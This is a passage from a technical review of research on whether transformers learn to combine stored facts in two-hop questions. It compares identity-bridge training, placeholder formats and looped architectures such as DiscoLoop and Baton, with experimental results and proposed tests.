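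Two of their other experiments varied ratio and size separately. In one, they raised the ratio of deducible to other facts from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping the total at 100,000. Accuracy improved at first and then levelled off, so raising the ratio can help even when the training set doesn't grow. In the other, they enlarged the graph from 1,000 to 10,000 entities while keeping the ratio constant and the number of facts per entity at ten. Accuracy generally fell, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that adding entities had no effect.

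Training time may explain this difference. Every network trained for the same number of steps, which gave about 1,000 passes through the smallest graph but about 100 through the largest. Wang and colleagues compared their networks after equal numbers of passes.

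## Whether new training data can repair a standard transformer

Adding more ordinary two-hop questions makes a standard transformer generalize sooner to held-out II questions but doesn't help it with OO questions. Two groups therefore kept the architecture and added a different kind of training example. Lin and colleagues added statements that map an entity to itself, such as "Michelle → Michelle". Venuto and Venuto repeated every atomic fact with a placeholder token in front. Neither addition contains new information about the invented world, but each enabled standard transformers to answer two-hop questions about facts never combined in training.

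### Teaching the network that Michelle is Michelle

Lin and colleagues call the self-mapping an *identity bridge*. They intend it to close the gap they found between Michelle as the output of (Barack, wife) and Michelle as an input in (Michelle, birth year).

Their task is much simpler than the one in the standard dataset. Subjects, bridges and answers are three separate sets of entities, with *N* subjects and *N* answers. The second step always uses the same relation, while the first step uses one of *C* relations, each leading to its own set of *N* bridges. Lin and colleagues call *C* the *complexity* of the task. At *C* = 1, Barack has only one relation, to his wife, so there is only one two-hop question about him. At *C* = 9, he has nine relations, each leading to a different person with a different birth year.

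The training data consists of single facts and identity examples, with no two-hop questions, so every two-hop question in the test is OOD. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks and three 12-layer transformers with the design features of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma, which are more recent families of language models.

At *C* = 1, the three modern designs answered almost all two-hop questions correctly. Their accuracy fell steadily as *C* rose to 9 but stayed above zero. The standard GPT-2 network declined in a similar way, which suggests that details such as the type of normalization or attention matter little here.

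Lin and colleagues also kept the identity examples for only some of the bridge entities and masked or mislabelled the rest. Two-hop accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept. The network therefore seems to learn separately for each entity that it is the same entity as an input and as an output. If it had learned this as a general rule, examples about some entities should have helped with others.

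Stronger weight decay and smaller initial weights also improved accuracy at higher complexity. Both bring the two forms of Michelle closer together. To make the initial weights smaller, Lin and colleagues changed their standard deviation from the usual 0.02 to *d*^−γ, where *d* is the number of inputs to a weight matrix and γ is greater than 0.5. In a network trained this way at *C* = 2, a direct link from subjects to answers appeared before the network could answer two-hop questions.

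### Why it works in a one-layer network

Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer model at *C* = 1. The model gives equal attention to every token, so each input token simply adds its own score to every possible output, and the output with the highest total wins. A table *W*, with a row for each input token and a column for each output, describes the whole model. The argument has four steps:

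1. After the model fits the training set, gradient descent keeps increasing the scores. The weights then move towards a solution that gets every training example right by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights.
2. *W* is the product of two trained matrices, *E* and *P*. For a given *W*, the smallest possible value of ½(‖*E*‖² + ‖*P*‖²) is its *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. A low nuclear norm favours tables whose rows repeat a few shared patterns.
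3. Michelle's row must give high scores to Michelle, because of the identity example, and to 1964, because of her birth year. Barack's row must give a high score to Michelle. No training example sets his score for 1964.
4. The nuclear norm is lower if Barack's row resembles Michelle's, so he also gets a positive score for 1964.

The proof includes an example with specific numbers. Michelle's row gives 2 to Michelle and 1 to 1964, and Barack's row gives 1 to Michelle and *x* to 1964. Leaving out the small scores for unrelated entities, the nuclear norm of these four numbers is

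√(6 + *x*² + 2|1 − 2*x*|)

This is about 2.83 at *x* = 0, falls to 2.5 at *x* = 0.5, and rises to 3 at *x* = 1. At the minimum, Barack's row is exactly half of Michelle's. The table shows how the scores then combine. "Wife" raises the scores of all bridges and lowers those of all answers, while "birth year" does the reverse.

| Input | Score for Michelle | Score for 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle | 2 | 1 |
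| Barack | 1 | 0.5 |
| wife | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| birth year | −1 | 1 |
| (Barack, wife) | 1.5 | 0 |
| (Michelle, birth year) | 1 | 2 |
| (Barack, wife, birth year) | 0.5 | 1 |

The last row gives the correct answer to a question that wasn't in the training data. Other years score only 0.5 there, because Barack's row doesn't favour them.

Lin and colleagues prove that, with identity examples and enough entities, the solution with the lowest nuclear norm answers every two-hop question correctly. Without identity examples, it answers none correctly, because Barack's link to Michelle outweighs any link to 1964. The proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds this solution, but the scores in trained models closely matched the solution's scores.

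Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the connection to the nuclear norm in *Generalization or Hallucination?*. They found that a one-layer transformer with two separately trained matrices could transfer associations to new subjects, but one that trained only their product, as a single matrix, could not, although both can represent the same solutions.

### A link that bypasses the bridge

Lin and colleagues call the one-layer solution a shortcut because it links Barack to 1964 without a separate step that finds Michelle. With the numbers above, if the question leaves out "wife", the total for (Barack, birth year) is 0 for Michelle and 1.5 for 1964, so the model gives Barack his wife's birth year.

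This also explains why complexity matters. A link that ignores the first relation gives the same answer to all *C* questions about Barack, and that answer can be right for at most one of them, so its accuracy is at most 50% at *C* = 2 and 11% at *C* = 9. To do better, the network must also use the first relation. Lin and colleagues think small initial weights and weight decay help because they align the state for (Barack, wife) with the bridge.

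The one-layer model also failed on three-hop questions after training on single facts and identity examples. It succeeded once training included the two-hop questions within each chain, which a network that had learned a reusable step shouldn't have needed.

The same tendency can produce false conclusions. Huang and colleagues taught five pretrained language models which cities invented people lived in and, for a fifth of the people, which language they spoke. The models then inferred the other people's languages from their cities. They also learned to infer one property from another that had no real connection to it, such as a person's programming language from their country, though usually less reliably.

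Identity examples can help with another well-known failure, the *reversal curse*. A model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob often fails when asked who Bob's wife is. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A 1-billion-parameter language model then answered up to 40% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. Their proof for a one-layer transformer also relies on the nuclear norm, and it assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites. The improvement on reversed questions suggests that identity examples encourage associations in general and don't specifically teach a network to chain facts.

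### Are identity examples necessary?

In a simplified setting, *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proves that they are. It treats two-hop reasoning as a form of analogy, in which a network may transfer a property from one entity to another if the two share a different property. Barack and Michelle share a property if "Michelle" is the answer to both (Barack, wife) and an identity question about Michelle. The network can then transfer Michelle's birth year to Barack.

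Their model has one attention layer and one linear layer, which they train in that order. All token embeddings start at right angles to each other, so the model does not initially represent Barack and Michelle as similar. With identity examples, training gives the two names almost the same direction after the attention layer, and the model answers every test question correctly. Without them, the two stay nearly at right angles, and the model answers only one in *N* questions correctly, where *N* is the number of chains.

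Ordinary end-to-end training of a GPT-2 network gave similar results. The similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between the network's representations of the subject and the bridge.

| Network | Identity examples | Similarity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | yes | 0.913 | 100% |
| One layer | no | 0.006 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | yes | 0.964 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.016 | 0% |

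However, the test question in this study is (Barack, birth year), without "wife". The theorem therefore describes the direct link that Lin and colleagues call a shortcut, and it applies only when training contains no two-hop questions. Identity examples aren't a general requirement for combining facts, since Wang and colleagues' standard network learned to answer II questions without them.

Training order mattered in related experiments on analogy. A GPT-2 network answered all test questions correctly when it learned the transferable property last, but only 0.7% when the last thing it learned was that the two entities shared a property. If the same holds for two-hop questions, adding identity examples after a network has learned all its facts may be too late.

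### A placeholder in front of single facts

Venuto and Venuto kept the two-hop training questions and tried to extend what the network learns from them to OOD facts. In addition to the usual statement (*b*, *r*₂, *t*), they presented each atomic fact as

(*m*, *b*, *r*₂, *t*)

The placeholder, *m*, comes before the entity and shifts the rest of the statement by one position. It is excluded from the loss. The table compares the formats.

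| Format | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Michelle | birth year | | 1964 |
| Placeholder statement | placeholder | Michelle | birth year | 1964 |
| Two-hop question | Barack | wife | birth year | 1964 |

In the placeholder statement, "birth year" is in the same position as in the two-hop question. Michelle is in the position where the network forms the state that represents her when it processes a two-hop question.

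The main experiment used 200 entities, each with all 20 relations, for 4,000 atomic facts. Of these, 3,800 were ID and 200 were OOD. At φ = 12.6, training contained 47,880 two-hop questions, all built from ID facts. The network was the usual eight-layer transformer. Its accuracy on OO questions stayed near zero without placeholder statements, but when they were added, it rose late in training and reached 100%.

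#### What the repair depends on

Venuto and Venuto then removed one part of the training data at a time. They also repeated most of the experiments in the standard world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations.

| Training data | OO questions, small world | OO questions, standard world |
|---|---|---|
| All facts in both formats | complete success | incomplete by the end of training |
| No ID facts in the placeholder format | failure | failure |
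| Only some OOD facts in the placeholder format | partial success | failure |
| No two-hop questions | failure | not tested |

The second row of results shows that the network needs more than an OOD fact in the right position. It also needs ID facts in the same format, probably because they connect the placeholder statements to the two-hop questions it has learned to answer. When trained without any two-hop questions, the network failed on II questions too, so the new format alone can't teach a network to combine facts.

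In the standard world, the network generalized much later and had not reached full accuracy when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect it would eventually do so, but they lacked the computing resources to check. They attribute the delay to the lower density of the larger world, where each entity has only 20 of the 200 relations. But as in the small world, each entity has 20 facts, and each relation appears in about 200 facts on average.

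Training time may be a better explanation. The standard world has ten times as many facts, so at the same φ, the same number of training steps makes only about a tenth as many passes through the data. So the failure with partial exposure could also be a delay, as Venuto and Venuto acknowledge.

#### Identity examples in the same world

Venuto and Venuto also tried identity examples in the small world, without two-hop training questions. The network fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on both II and OO questions stayed at zero.

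This is consistent with the decline that Lin and colleagues found at higher complexity. Each person now has 400 possible two-hop questions (20 first relations times 20 second relations), compared with at most nine in the earlier task. A direct link from a person to an answer helps little here.

Identity examples couldn't replace two-hop training in this world, but they might still help a network that also learns from two-hop questions about ID facts. Under the storage view, a standard transformer trained on both should still fail on OO questions, because an identity example doesn't require the upper layers to store Michelle's birth year. If the main obstacle is instead the mismatch between Michelle as an output and as an input, accuracy on OO questions should improve.

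### What the placeholder format changes

#### A second copy in the upper layers?

The storage view holds only if placeholder statements lead the network to store OOD facts in its upper layers, and the format doesn't force it to do so. Michelle is an input token, so layers 1 to 5 could look up her birth year just as they do for a bare statement. The network would then need no extra copy of the fact, and it would still fail on OO questions.

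The network may instead keep Michelle's state at the second position until layer 5 and retrieve the year in layers 6 to 8. Two-hop training has already created this lookup for ID facts, so the network could reuse it for placeholder statements. OOD facts in the same format would then use the same lookup and end up in the upper layers. This would also explain why the method fails when only OOD facts appear in the new format, since nothing in training then leads the network to use the upper layers for such statements.

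The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. Counting stored facts doesn't predict the result, because the lower layers already contain all the facts needed for placeholder statements.

#### Another form of exposure?

The result rules out the strict requirement of Ye and colleagues, but the network may still need to train on each fact in a form that matches the second step, which is a weaker requirement. The partial success with some OOD facts supports this, although Venuto and Venuto report only overall accuracy on OO questions. If the network learns fact by fact, most of its correct answers should be to questions whose second fact appeared in a placeholder statement.

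Such practice requires far fewer examples than the usual kind. A placeholder statement adds one example per fact, whereas the average ID fact in this dataset is the second step in 12.6 two-hop questions. But the method still falls short of systematic generalization, because the network doesn't learn to use every fact it can state. The nine formats that Karmim and colleagues tested added material only about people whose facts were already combined in training, so the formats' failure with other people doesn't conflict with this result.

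#### Closer representations?

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format leads the network to process ID and OOD facts the same way. This fits the representation view, because the network can use the same lookup for placeholder statements and two-hop questions only if it represents Michelle similarly when she appears as a token after the placeholder and when she is the result of (Malia, mother). Once the two representations match, the upper layers can apply what they learn from placeholder statements to two-hop questions.

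However, the format, like the upper-layer training by Zhang and colleagues, supplies both the fact and a suitable form, so the result doesn't show which of the two was missing before.

The result also fits the pattern-matching view, which treats (placeholder, Michelle) and (Malia, mother) as interchangeable beginnings. When all ID facts are in the new format, the two beginnings share about 12.6 second relations in training, which is strong evidence that they can be swapped. The view fits OO questions only if bare statements also count as evidence, because (Barack, wife) is an OOD fact and begins no two-hop training question.

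#### The missing measurements

Venuto and Venuto report accuracy but no patching, logit-lens readings or comparisons of hidden states. They also test only II and OO questions, so their results don't separate the format's effect on the first step from its effect on the second.

The most useful measurement would be to block attention from "birth year" to "Michelle" in placeholder statements about OOD facts, first in layers 1 to 5 and then in layers 6 to 8. If the network fails to answer only when attention is blocked in layers 6 to 8, training on the placeholder format has taught the upper layers to retrieve these facts. If it fails only when attention is blocked in layers 1 to 5, the lower layers handle the placeholder statements, and the storage view can't explain why the upper layers would have learned the facts they need for OO questions.

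Ye and colleagues' transplant test could show whether the representations match. The test would check whether Michelle's layer 5 state from a placeholder statement works as a bridge in an unrelated two-hop question. Repeating it during training would show whether the state starts to work as a bridge before the network starts answering OO questions, as the representation view predicts.

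## Whether reusing the same layers repairs the failure

If a standard transformer fails on OO questions because its upper layers lack the OOD facts, a network that applies the same layers twice should succeed, since its second pass can look up any fact that its first pass can. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving layers 5 to 8 of their network the same weights as layers 1 to 4. At φ = 12.6, the network learned to answer OO questions, though much later than held-out II questions. With separate weights, it never answered any OO questions.

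Later experiments gave conflicting results. Looped transformers learned to answer OO questions in experiments by Kohli and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. But they scored only 8.3% in Fu and colleagues' two-graph test, and at most 1.2% in Zhang and Chen's version of it. Fu and colleagues solved the task with a modified design, but that design also failed when Zhang and Chen rebuilt it.

### Looping on the standard dataset

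Kohli and colleagues built a block *f* of four layers and applied it *R* times, each time feeding its output back in as its input:

*h*⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = *f*(*h*⁽ʳ⁾), for *r* = 0, ..., *R* − 1

They trained these networks on the standard dataset at φ = 7.2.

| Network | Layers with their own weights | Layers applied | OO questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1 | 4 | 4 | never learned |
| Standard | 8 | 8 | never learned |
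| *R* = 2 | 4 | 8 | learned after about 7,000 epochs |
| *R* = 4 | 4 | 16 | learned after about 2,000 epochs |

The *R* = 1 network has as many weights as the looped ones, so a small number of weights doesn't explain their success. The standard network does as much computation as the *R* = 2 network, so depth alone doesn't explain it either.

An epoch takes about 613 training steps at their batch size, so the *R* = 2 network succeeded after roughly 4.3 million steps and the *R* = 4 network after roughly 1.2 million. The *R* = 4 network also took fewer hours, although each of its training steps requires more computation. The storage view doesn't predict this speed-up, because two passes already give both reasoning steps of a question access to every fact.

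The network learned in three stages. It first fitted the training set, then learned to answer held-out II questions, and began to answer OO questions only when its II accuracy was almost perfect. In the first stage, the *R* = 2 network answered training questions correctly even though the logit lens could not reliably find the bridge entity. In the second stage, the bridge became readable for II questions, and the correct answer appeared at a greater depth.

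To check that the network uses the bridge, Kohli and colleagues corrupted the start of a question, such as (Barack, wife), and then restored the original state at "wife", one layer at a time. Restoring it after any of the four layers in the first pass helped recover the answer.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with the same kind of data and two passes through four layers. Their GPT-2 network reached 97% on IO questions and 84% on OO questions. A network with the newer Llama design reached 83% and 54%.

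They attribute the success to the form of the bridge. At the end of the first pass, the cosine similarity between the bridge state and the bridge entity's embedding was 0.68, compared with 0.35 at the same depth in their standard network. One layer later, the bridge state's similarity to the state the entity produces when given as input was 0.81, compared with about zero. Sharing layers made the facts available to both steps and brought the two forms of the bridge closer together. We can't tell from the success of a plain looped network which of these changes mattered more.

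### Chains longer than those in training

A network that has learned a reusable step should be able to repeat it. Kohli and colleagues tested this in a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations, with 15,000 questions for each chain length. They started training with two-hop questions and added the next length whenever accuracy on held-out questions reached 95%. The longer test chains used ID facts, so this experiment tests whether the network can handle longer chains, but not whether it can use facts it never combined during training.

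More passes during training let the networks learn longer chains, up to 13 hops at *R* = 6 and 16 hops at *R* = 8. With the same number of passes at test time, the networks performed poorly on longer chains. With extra passes at test time, the *R* = 6 network reached 17 hops and the *R* = 8 network reached 24. Networks trained with four passes or fewer did not benefit from extra passes. Standard networks with 8, 16 or 24 layers did not extend to longer chains at all.

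Another network trained with a random number of passes, between two and eight, for each batch. It needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, but then fewer than 8,000 for each additional hop up to about 20. This suggests that most of the training went into finding a general way to follow a hop. When all networks trained on chains of up to 12 hops, this network and the *R* = 8 network both reached 19 hops, compared with 14 for *R* = 6.

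The networks don't need a separate pass for every hop, since the *R* = 8 network learned 16 hops in eight passes. The lookups may also overlap. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tracked how clearly probes could detect the current entity and the next one in a looped network processing 20-hop chains. The score for the current entity rose from 0.05 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.42, while the score for the next entity had already risen from 0.003 to 0.40.

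Too many passes make the answers worse, a problem known as *overthinking*. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any other token. The gap widened over the early passes and then shrank, and its peak was lower for longer chains. It shrank more slowly in the varying network than in the others, but that network didn't improve further beyond 15 passes. Feeding the original input in again at every pass, a remedy from earlier work, didn't solve the problem.

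A partial remedy is to stop the network once its prediction barely changes between passes and is reasonably confident. Checking only that the prediction had settled often stopped the network too early, because a prediction can stay uncertain from one pass to the next.

These results depend on the initial weights. Kohli and colleagues chose ones that make each layer pass its input on unchanged. With ordinary random initial weights, five runs of the *R* = 5 network ranged from no benefit from extra passes to a clear benefit.

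Results on an earlier version of the dataset were also misleading. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to solve chains of 80, but patching showed that they relied mainly on the last few relations. In the final version, no relation maps two entities to the same one, so the last few relations alone no longer reveal the answer.

### DiscoLoop: adding a decoded embedding

Fu and colleagues had found that a correction to the bridge state between passes almost eliminated their plain looped network's errors. Their architecture, DiscoLoop, builds a similar correction into the network. Between passes, it changes the hidden state *H* at every position as follows:

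*H*new = *H* + α · RMSNorm(Φ(*H*))

Φ(*H*) = Σᵥ *p*ᵥ(*H*) *W*[*v*]

Here *p*ᵥ(*H*) is the probability that the output layer assigns to token *v* given *H*, and *W*[*v*] is that token's embedding. If the network gives "Michelle" a probability near 1 at "wife", Φ(*H*) is almost exactly the embedding of "Michelle". RMSNorm rescales the vector, and α sets how much of it to add. The original state stays in the sum, so the next pass receives both forms of the bridge. Because Φ averages over all tokens instead of picking one, gradients can pass through it during training.

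On the two-graph dataset, with α = 1 and two passes, DiscoLoop passed 80% accuracy on both ID and OOD questions shortly after epoch 500 and reached nearly perfect accuracy on both within 3,000 epochs. The plain looped network ended far lower, and a standard network with the same depth stayed below 20% on ID questions and near zero on OOD ones.

Fu and colleagues also read the network's answer after only the first pass. Early in training, almost all of these answers to the two-hop training questions were correct, so the network had memorized them within a single pass. Around epoch 500, first-pass accuracy dropped sharply towards zero just as accuracy on new questions jumped. In the plain looped network, first-pass accuracy declined later and more gradually. The researchers conclude that looping favours combining facts over memorizing answers, and that the decoded embedding strengthens this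 effect.

The pattern held for English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie" and for questions that name the relations in reverse order. DiscoLoop reached nearly 100% on ID questions and about 95% on OOD questions. Plain looping reached about 90% on ID questions but failed on OOD ones, especially those in reverse order.

For longer chains, Fu and colleagues trained networks with three passes on 5,000 two-hop and 5,000 three-hop questions, in addition to the atomic facts. The approximate results were:

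| Questions | Plain looped network | DiscoLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, ID | 40% | nearly 100% |
| Two-hop, OOD | 5% | 90% |
| Three-hop, ID | mostly failed | nearly 100% |
| Three-hop, OOD | near 0% | 65% |

DiscoLoop's OOD accuracy falls noticeably with one more hop. If each handover of a bridge succeeded independently 90% of the time, two handovers would both succeed 81% of the time, so accumulated independent errors alone do not seem to explain the drop.

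Fu and colleagues then pretrained three language models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational and mathematical text. Each model applied its 24 layers four times. Across seven standard benchmarks, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5, compared with 49.3 for plain looping and 49.8 for PonderLM, an earlier design that passes on only the embeddings. After about 13 billion tokens, DiscoLoop's training loss fell below that of plain looping, by at most about 0.01.

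This is a modest gain from one run of each design. The benchmarks also test general language ability and reading comprehension, so the higher average doesn't show that the model combines stored facts more reliably.

### Baton: keeping the bridge in a separate slot

Zhang and Chen developed Baton, a family of looped transformers that also passes the bridge on as an embedding but keeps it apart from the hidden state. The networks apply four layers twice and learn from sentences such as "Barack 's wife 's birth-year is 1964 ." Every position has an extra slot, which works in three steps:

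1. In the first pass, the slot holds the embedding of the token at that position.
2. Between passes, the network replaces this with a decoded prediction, using the same weighted average Φ as DiscoLoop.
3. In the second pass, later positions can read the slot. At "is", the network can therefore read Michelle's embedding almost as if the sentence had named her.

The three variants differ in where the decoded prediction comes from. Baton-H takes it from the ordinary hidden state. Baton-Q₀ uses extra states that start from the embedding of "is", which makes them more likely to compute the same thing as in a bare statement. After "Barack 's wife", for example, they should produce Michelle. Baton-Q does the same but stores the result one position earlier.

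Under the answer-only loss, Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ reached 98–100% on OOD questions and still scored 96–100% at the end of training. Baton-Q peaked at 78–91% and then fell to 6–56%. Each of these networks had at most 3,000 more parameters than the plain looped network, so added size can't explain the difference.

Zhang and Chen propose three conditions for success. They also use them to explain why other designs fail on their dataset.

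| Condition | Requirement | Designs that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Same lookup | Both steps use the computation that answers single facts | standard transformer |
| Token form | The bridge enters the second step as its token embedding | plain looped transformer |
| No copying | The answer position can't read a decoded copy of its first-pass answer | DiscoLoop, Baton-Q |

They then changed one condition at a time, with four runs for each change. The table gives average OOD accuracy.

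| Network | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H, next-token loss | restore the same lookup | 0% at its peak | 93% at its peak |
| Baton-Q₀, answer-only loss | remove the token form | 99% at the end | 2% at the end |
| Baton-Q, answer-only loss | prevent copying | 29% at the end | 80% at the end |

The same-lookup test uses the next-token loss because that loss trains Baton-H to predict "birth-year" at the position where it should compute Michelle. Removing this one target from training let the network compute Michelle there, although its accuracy later declined.

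To remove the token form, Zhang and Chen put the undecoded hidden state into Baton-Q₀'s slot. The network still identified the correct bridge for at least 99.9% of OOD questions and answered 92% of ID questions. It had therefore learned to use the undecoded state only for people who had served as bridges in training. This is strong evidence for the representation view in networks that can use all their facts in both passes. It was also the only outcome the researchers predicted from their conditions before running the test.

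#### How copying weakens the second lookup

Baton-Q's decline shows why copying matters. In the bare statement "Michelle 's birth-year is 1964", the network computes 1964 in the first pass and stores it in the slot at "birth-year". In the second pass, it can copy the year from this slot instead of looking it up again at "is".

Two-hop questions keep training the lookup at "is" for people in the first graph. Only bare statements train it for people in the second graph, so once the network copies the answer instead of looking it up, the lookup gets no more training for them. Zhang and Chen tested this by putting a wrong answer into the slot. At epoch 500, the network copied the wrong answer for 32% of facts from the second graph. By the end of training, it copied it for 99% of facts from the second graph and none from the first.

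The correct answer's lead over the next-highest score at "is", measured after the first pass, fell from 4.2 to 0.9 for the second graph and rose from 7.0 to 13.5 for the first. The lookup that OOD questions need had weakened, even though the network could still recall every fact.

Hiding the slot kept final accuracy at 88–95% in three of the four runs, but in the fourth, accuracy still fell from 97% to 44%. Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee lasting success. With rotary positions, a common way to encode the order of tokens, Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ met all three, but their final accuracy averaged 71% and 82%.

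#### Do shared layers perform the same step?

Sharing weights allows both passes to perform the same lookup but doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow a path through a graph described in the input. One network advanced mainly one node per pass on some paths and mainly two on others.

Wu and colleagues then kept the network's layers fixed and trained small linear maps to adjust the hidden states before one extra pass. Without a map, the extra pass moved to the next node in 48.2% of cases. One map raised this to 99.6%, and another made the same layers move two nodes ahead in 98.2% of cases. The computation that shared layers perform therefore depends on the hidden states they receive. The network got its facts from the input, not from its weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about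 stored facts.

### Why DiscoLoop failed in the second study

Zhang and Chen ran DiscoLoop 32 times, with sentences and with the symbolic format that Fu and colleagues used. They varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the strength of the added embedding, among other settings. The model did not learn to answer OOD questions in any run. In the symbolic format, average accuracy was 11% on ID questions and zero on OOD ones.

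In every run, the network memorized the two-hop training answers in the first pass and kept doing so. The collapse that Fu and colleagues saw around epoch 500 never happened. DiscoLoop adds a decoded embedding at every position, including the one that produces the answer, so the second pass could copy the memorized answer.

Zhang and Chen confirmed this with an intervention. When they replaced the embedding at the answer position with a wrong entity's, the network answered with that entity on 99% of training questions and all test questions. Replacing the bridge's embedding with another person's almost never produced the answer for that person.

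They then removed the added embedding from the answer position alone and trained again. Two runs in the symbolic format reached 97% and 100% on OOD questions. In these networks, replacing the bridge's embedding changed the answer to match the new bridge in 94% and 99% of cases. Passing on the bridge as an embedding therefore works in both studies, but the studies disagree on whether the network avoids copying.

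It is still unclear why the original DiscoLoop avoided this failure. Fu and colleagues don't specify the model size, the position encoding or several training settings for this task, so Zhang and Chen could not repeat the experiment exactly. The two-position format isn't the cause, since DiscoLoop failed in their experiments with both sentences and symbols.

### Why plain looping gives different results

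The table compares the experiments that used plain looped networks, all trained with the answer-only loss. "Same graph" refers to the standard single-graph split and "separate graph" to the two-graph design.

| Experiment | φ | Source of OOD facts | Input | Passes | OOD accuracy, plain looping | OOD accuracy, DiscoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | same graph | symbols | 2 | rises slowly | not tested |
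| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | same graph | symbols | 2, 4 or 8 | rises after long training | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7.2 | same graph | symbols | 2 | 84% | not tested |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | separate graph | symbols | 2 | 8.3% | about 98% |
| Zhang and Chen | 2 | separate graph | symbols | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Zhang and Chen | 2 | separate graph | sentences | 2 | at most 1.2% | at most 1.2% |
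| Zhang and Chen | 4 | separate graph | sentences | 2 | at most 7.2% | not tested |

The number of passes can't explain the conflict, because two passes were enough to succeed on the standard dataset. The input format matters for ID questions but apparently not for OOD ones. When Zhang and Chen replaced sentences with symbols, the accuracy of plain looping rose from 15% to 78% on ID questions but stayed at zero on OOD questions. The ID result is close to the 71.1% Fu and colleagues found. Using rotary positions then reduced ID accuracy to 13%, because the network went back to memorizing answers in the first pass.

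Raising the ratio to φ = 4 wasn't enough by itself either. Plain looping then answered all ID questions but still almost no OOD ones. Zhang and Chen point out that both of their ratios are below those in the successful experiments, so a still higher ratio might help.

Training time is a less likely explanation than it first appears. Their runs lasted 3,000 epochs, fewer than the 7,000 that the *R* = 2 network of Kohli and colleagues needed, but used ten times the learning rate and ten times the weight decay. The product of learning rate, weight decay and number of steps roughly measures how much weight decay a network has undergone. It is about 6.6 for their runs and 4.3 for the *R* = 2 network, assuming that network's learning rate stayed constant after its initial rise.

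The separation of the graphs is the strongest remaining candidate, because it leaves the model with no training in reading the bridge states that OOD questions need. In the standard dataset, each entity is the bridge in about 273,600 / 2,000 ≈ 137 training questions. In the two-graph dataset at φ = 2, each entity in the first graph is the bridge in about 10,000 / 500 = 20 training questions, and no entity in the second graph is the bridge in any.

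The cosine similarities suggest that the ratio also matters. Zhang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.68 between the bridge state and the bridge's embedding, while Fu and colleagues measured only 0.327, even for ID questions. Separating the graphs can't explain that low value, because the bridges in ID questions had served as bridges in training. Using an entity as a bridge more often might bring its state and embedding closer together, although the networks and training settings also differed.

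No experiment has yet changed the separation of the graphs while keeping everything else the same. One could train a plain looped model on the two-graph dataset at a ratio of φ = 7.2, which would require 36,000 of the first graph's 50,000 chains, and on a single graph of the same size with the same share of OOD facts. If the model failed on OOD questions only with two graphs, the separation would be the cause. If it succeeded on both datasets, the low ratio in earlier experiments would explain their failures.

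## Training on every token and on real-world facts

Unlike language models, the looped networks that learned to combine OOD facts trained with the answer-only loss, as in the experiments of Fu and colleagues, and learned facts that a program had drawn at random. Researchers have changed each condition separately. Zhang and Chen kept invented facts but trained on every token, and two other groups used facts from Wikipedia and from Wikidata, a public database.

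### What the next word requires

In Zhang and Chen's miniature language, a two-hop sentence reads "Barack 's wife 's birth-year is 1964 ." At three points, the preceding words don't determine the next one, but a network can lower its loss there by memorizing which continuations appear in the training set. The last column gives this reduction per two-hop training sentence, in nats (the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms). The baseline is a predictor that has access to all the facts but treats all entities alike.

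| Sentence so far | Possible next word | Gain from memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| Barack 's | any of Barack's 10 relations | 0.12 |
| Barack 's wife | "is" or "'s" | 0.54 |
| Barack 's wife 's | any of Michelle's 10 relations | 1.37 |

The third point causes the most trouble. A bare statement trains the network to predict Michelle at "is", but in the two-hop sentence the second "'s" takes the place of that "is". Identifying Michelle there still helps reduce the next-token loss, because she has only 10 of the 50 relations, but the network must now output "birth-year" or "university" instead of "Michelle".

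The training set also contains only about two of the ten possible continuations for each ID beginning. Suppose "Barack 's wife 's" continues once with "birth-year" and once with "university". A network that has memorized this gives each word a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/10. This lowers its loss by log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats each time it predicts one of them, but doesn't help it answer new questions.

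### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhang and Chen trained their three Baton networks on every token. These networks feed the bridge into the second pass as a token embedding. The table gives average accuracy on OOD questions, with the range over runs in brackets.

| Network | Runs | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 4 | 69% (55–85%) | 12% (2–23%) |
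| Baton-Q₀ | 6 | 78% (50–98%) | 49% (14–86%) |

Baton-H fails because of the conflicting target at the third point. The other two avoid the conflict by computing the bridge in extra states. They learn to answer OOD questions but later lose the ability.

Stopping training early would help if the right stopping point were known. Zhang and Chen used half of the OOD questions to choose the best saved version of each Baton-Q₀ run, then tested that version on the other half. Four of the six runs scored 92–99%, and the other two scored 53% and 55%. Choosing the stopping point this way requires OOD questions, so the results don't show that ordinary training would preserve the ability.

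The next-token loss also lowers accuracy on questions about familiar facts. With four two-hop training sentences per ID fact, a plain looped network answered all held-out ID questions correctly when trained with the answer-only loss, but only 15% when trained with the next-token loss. A standard eight-layer transformer's accuracy fell from 74% to 30%.

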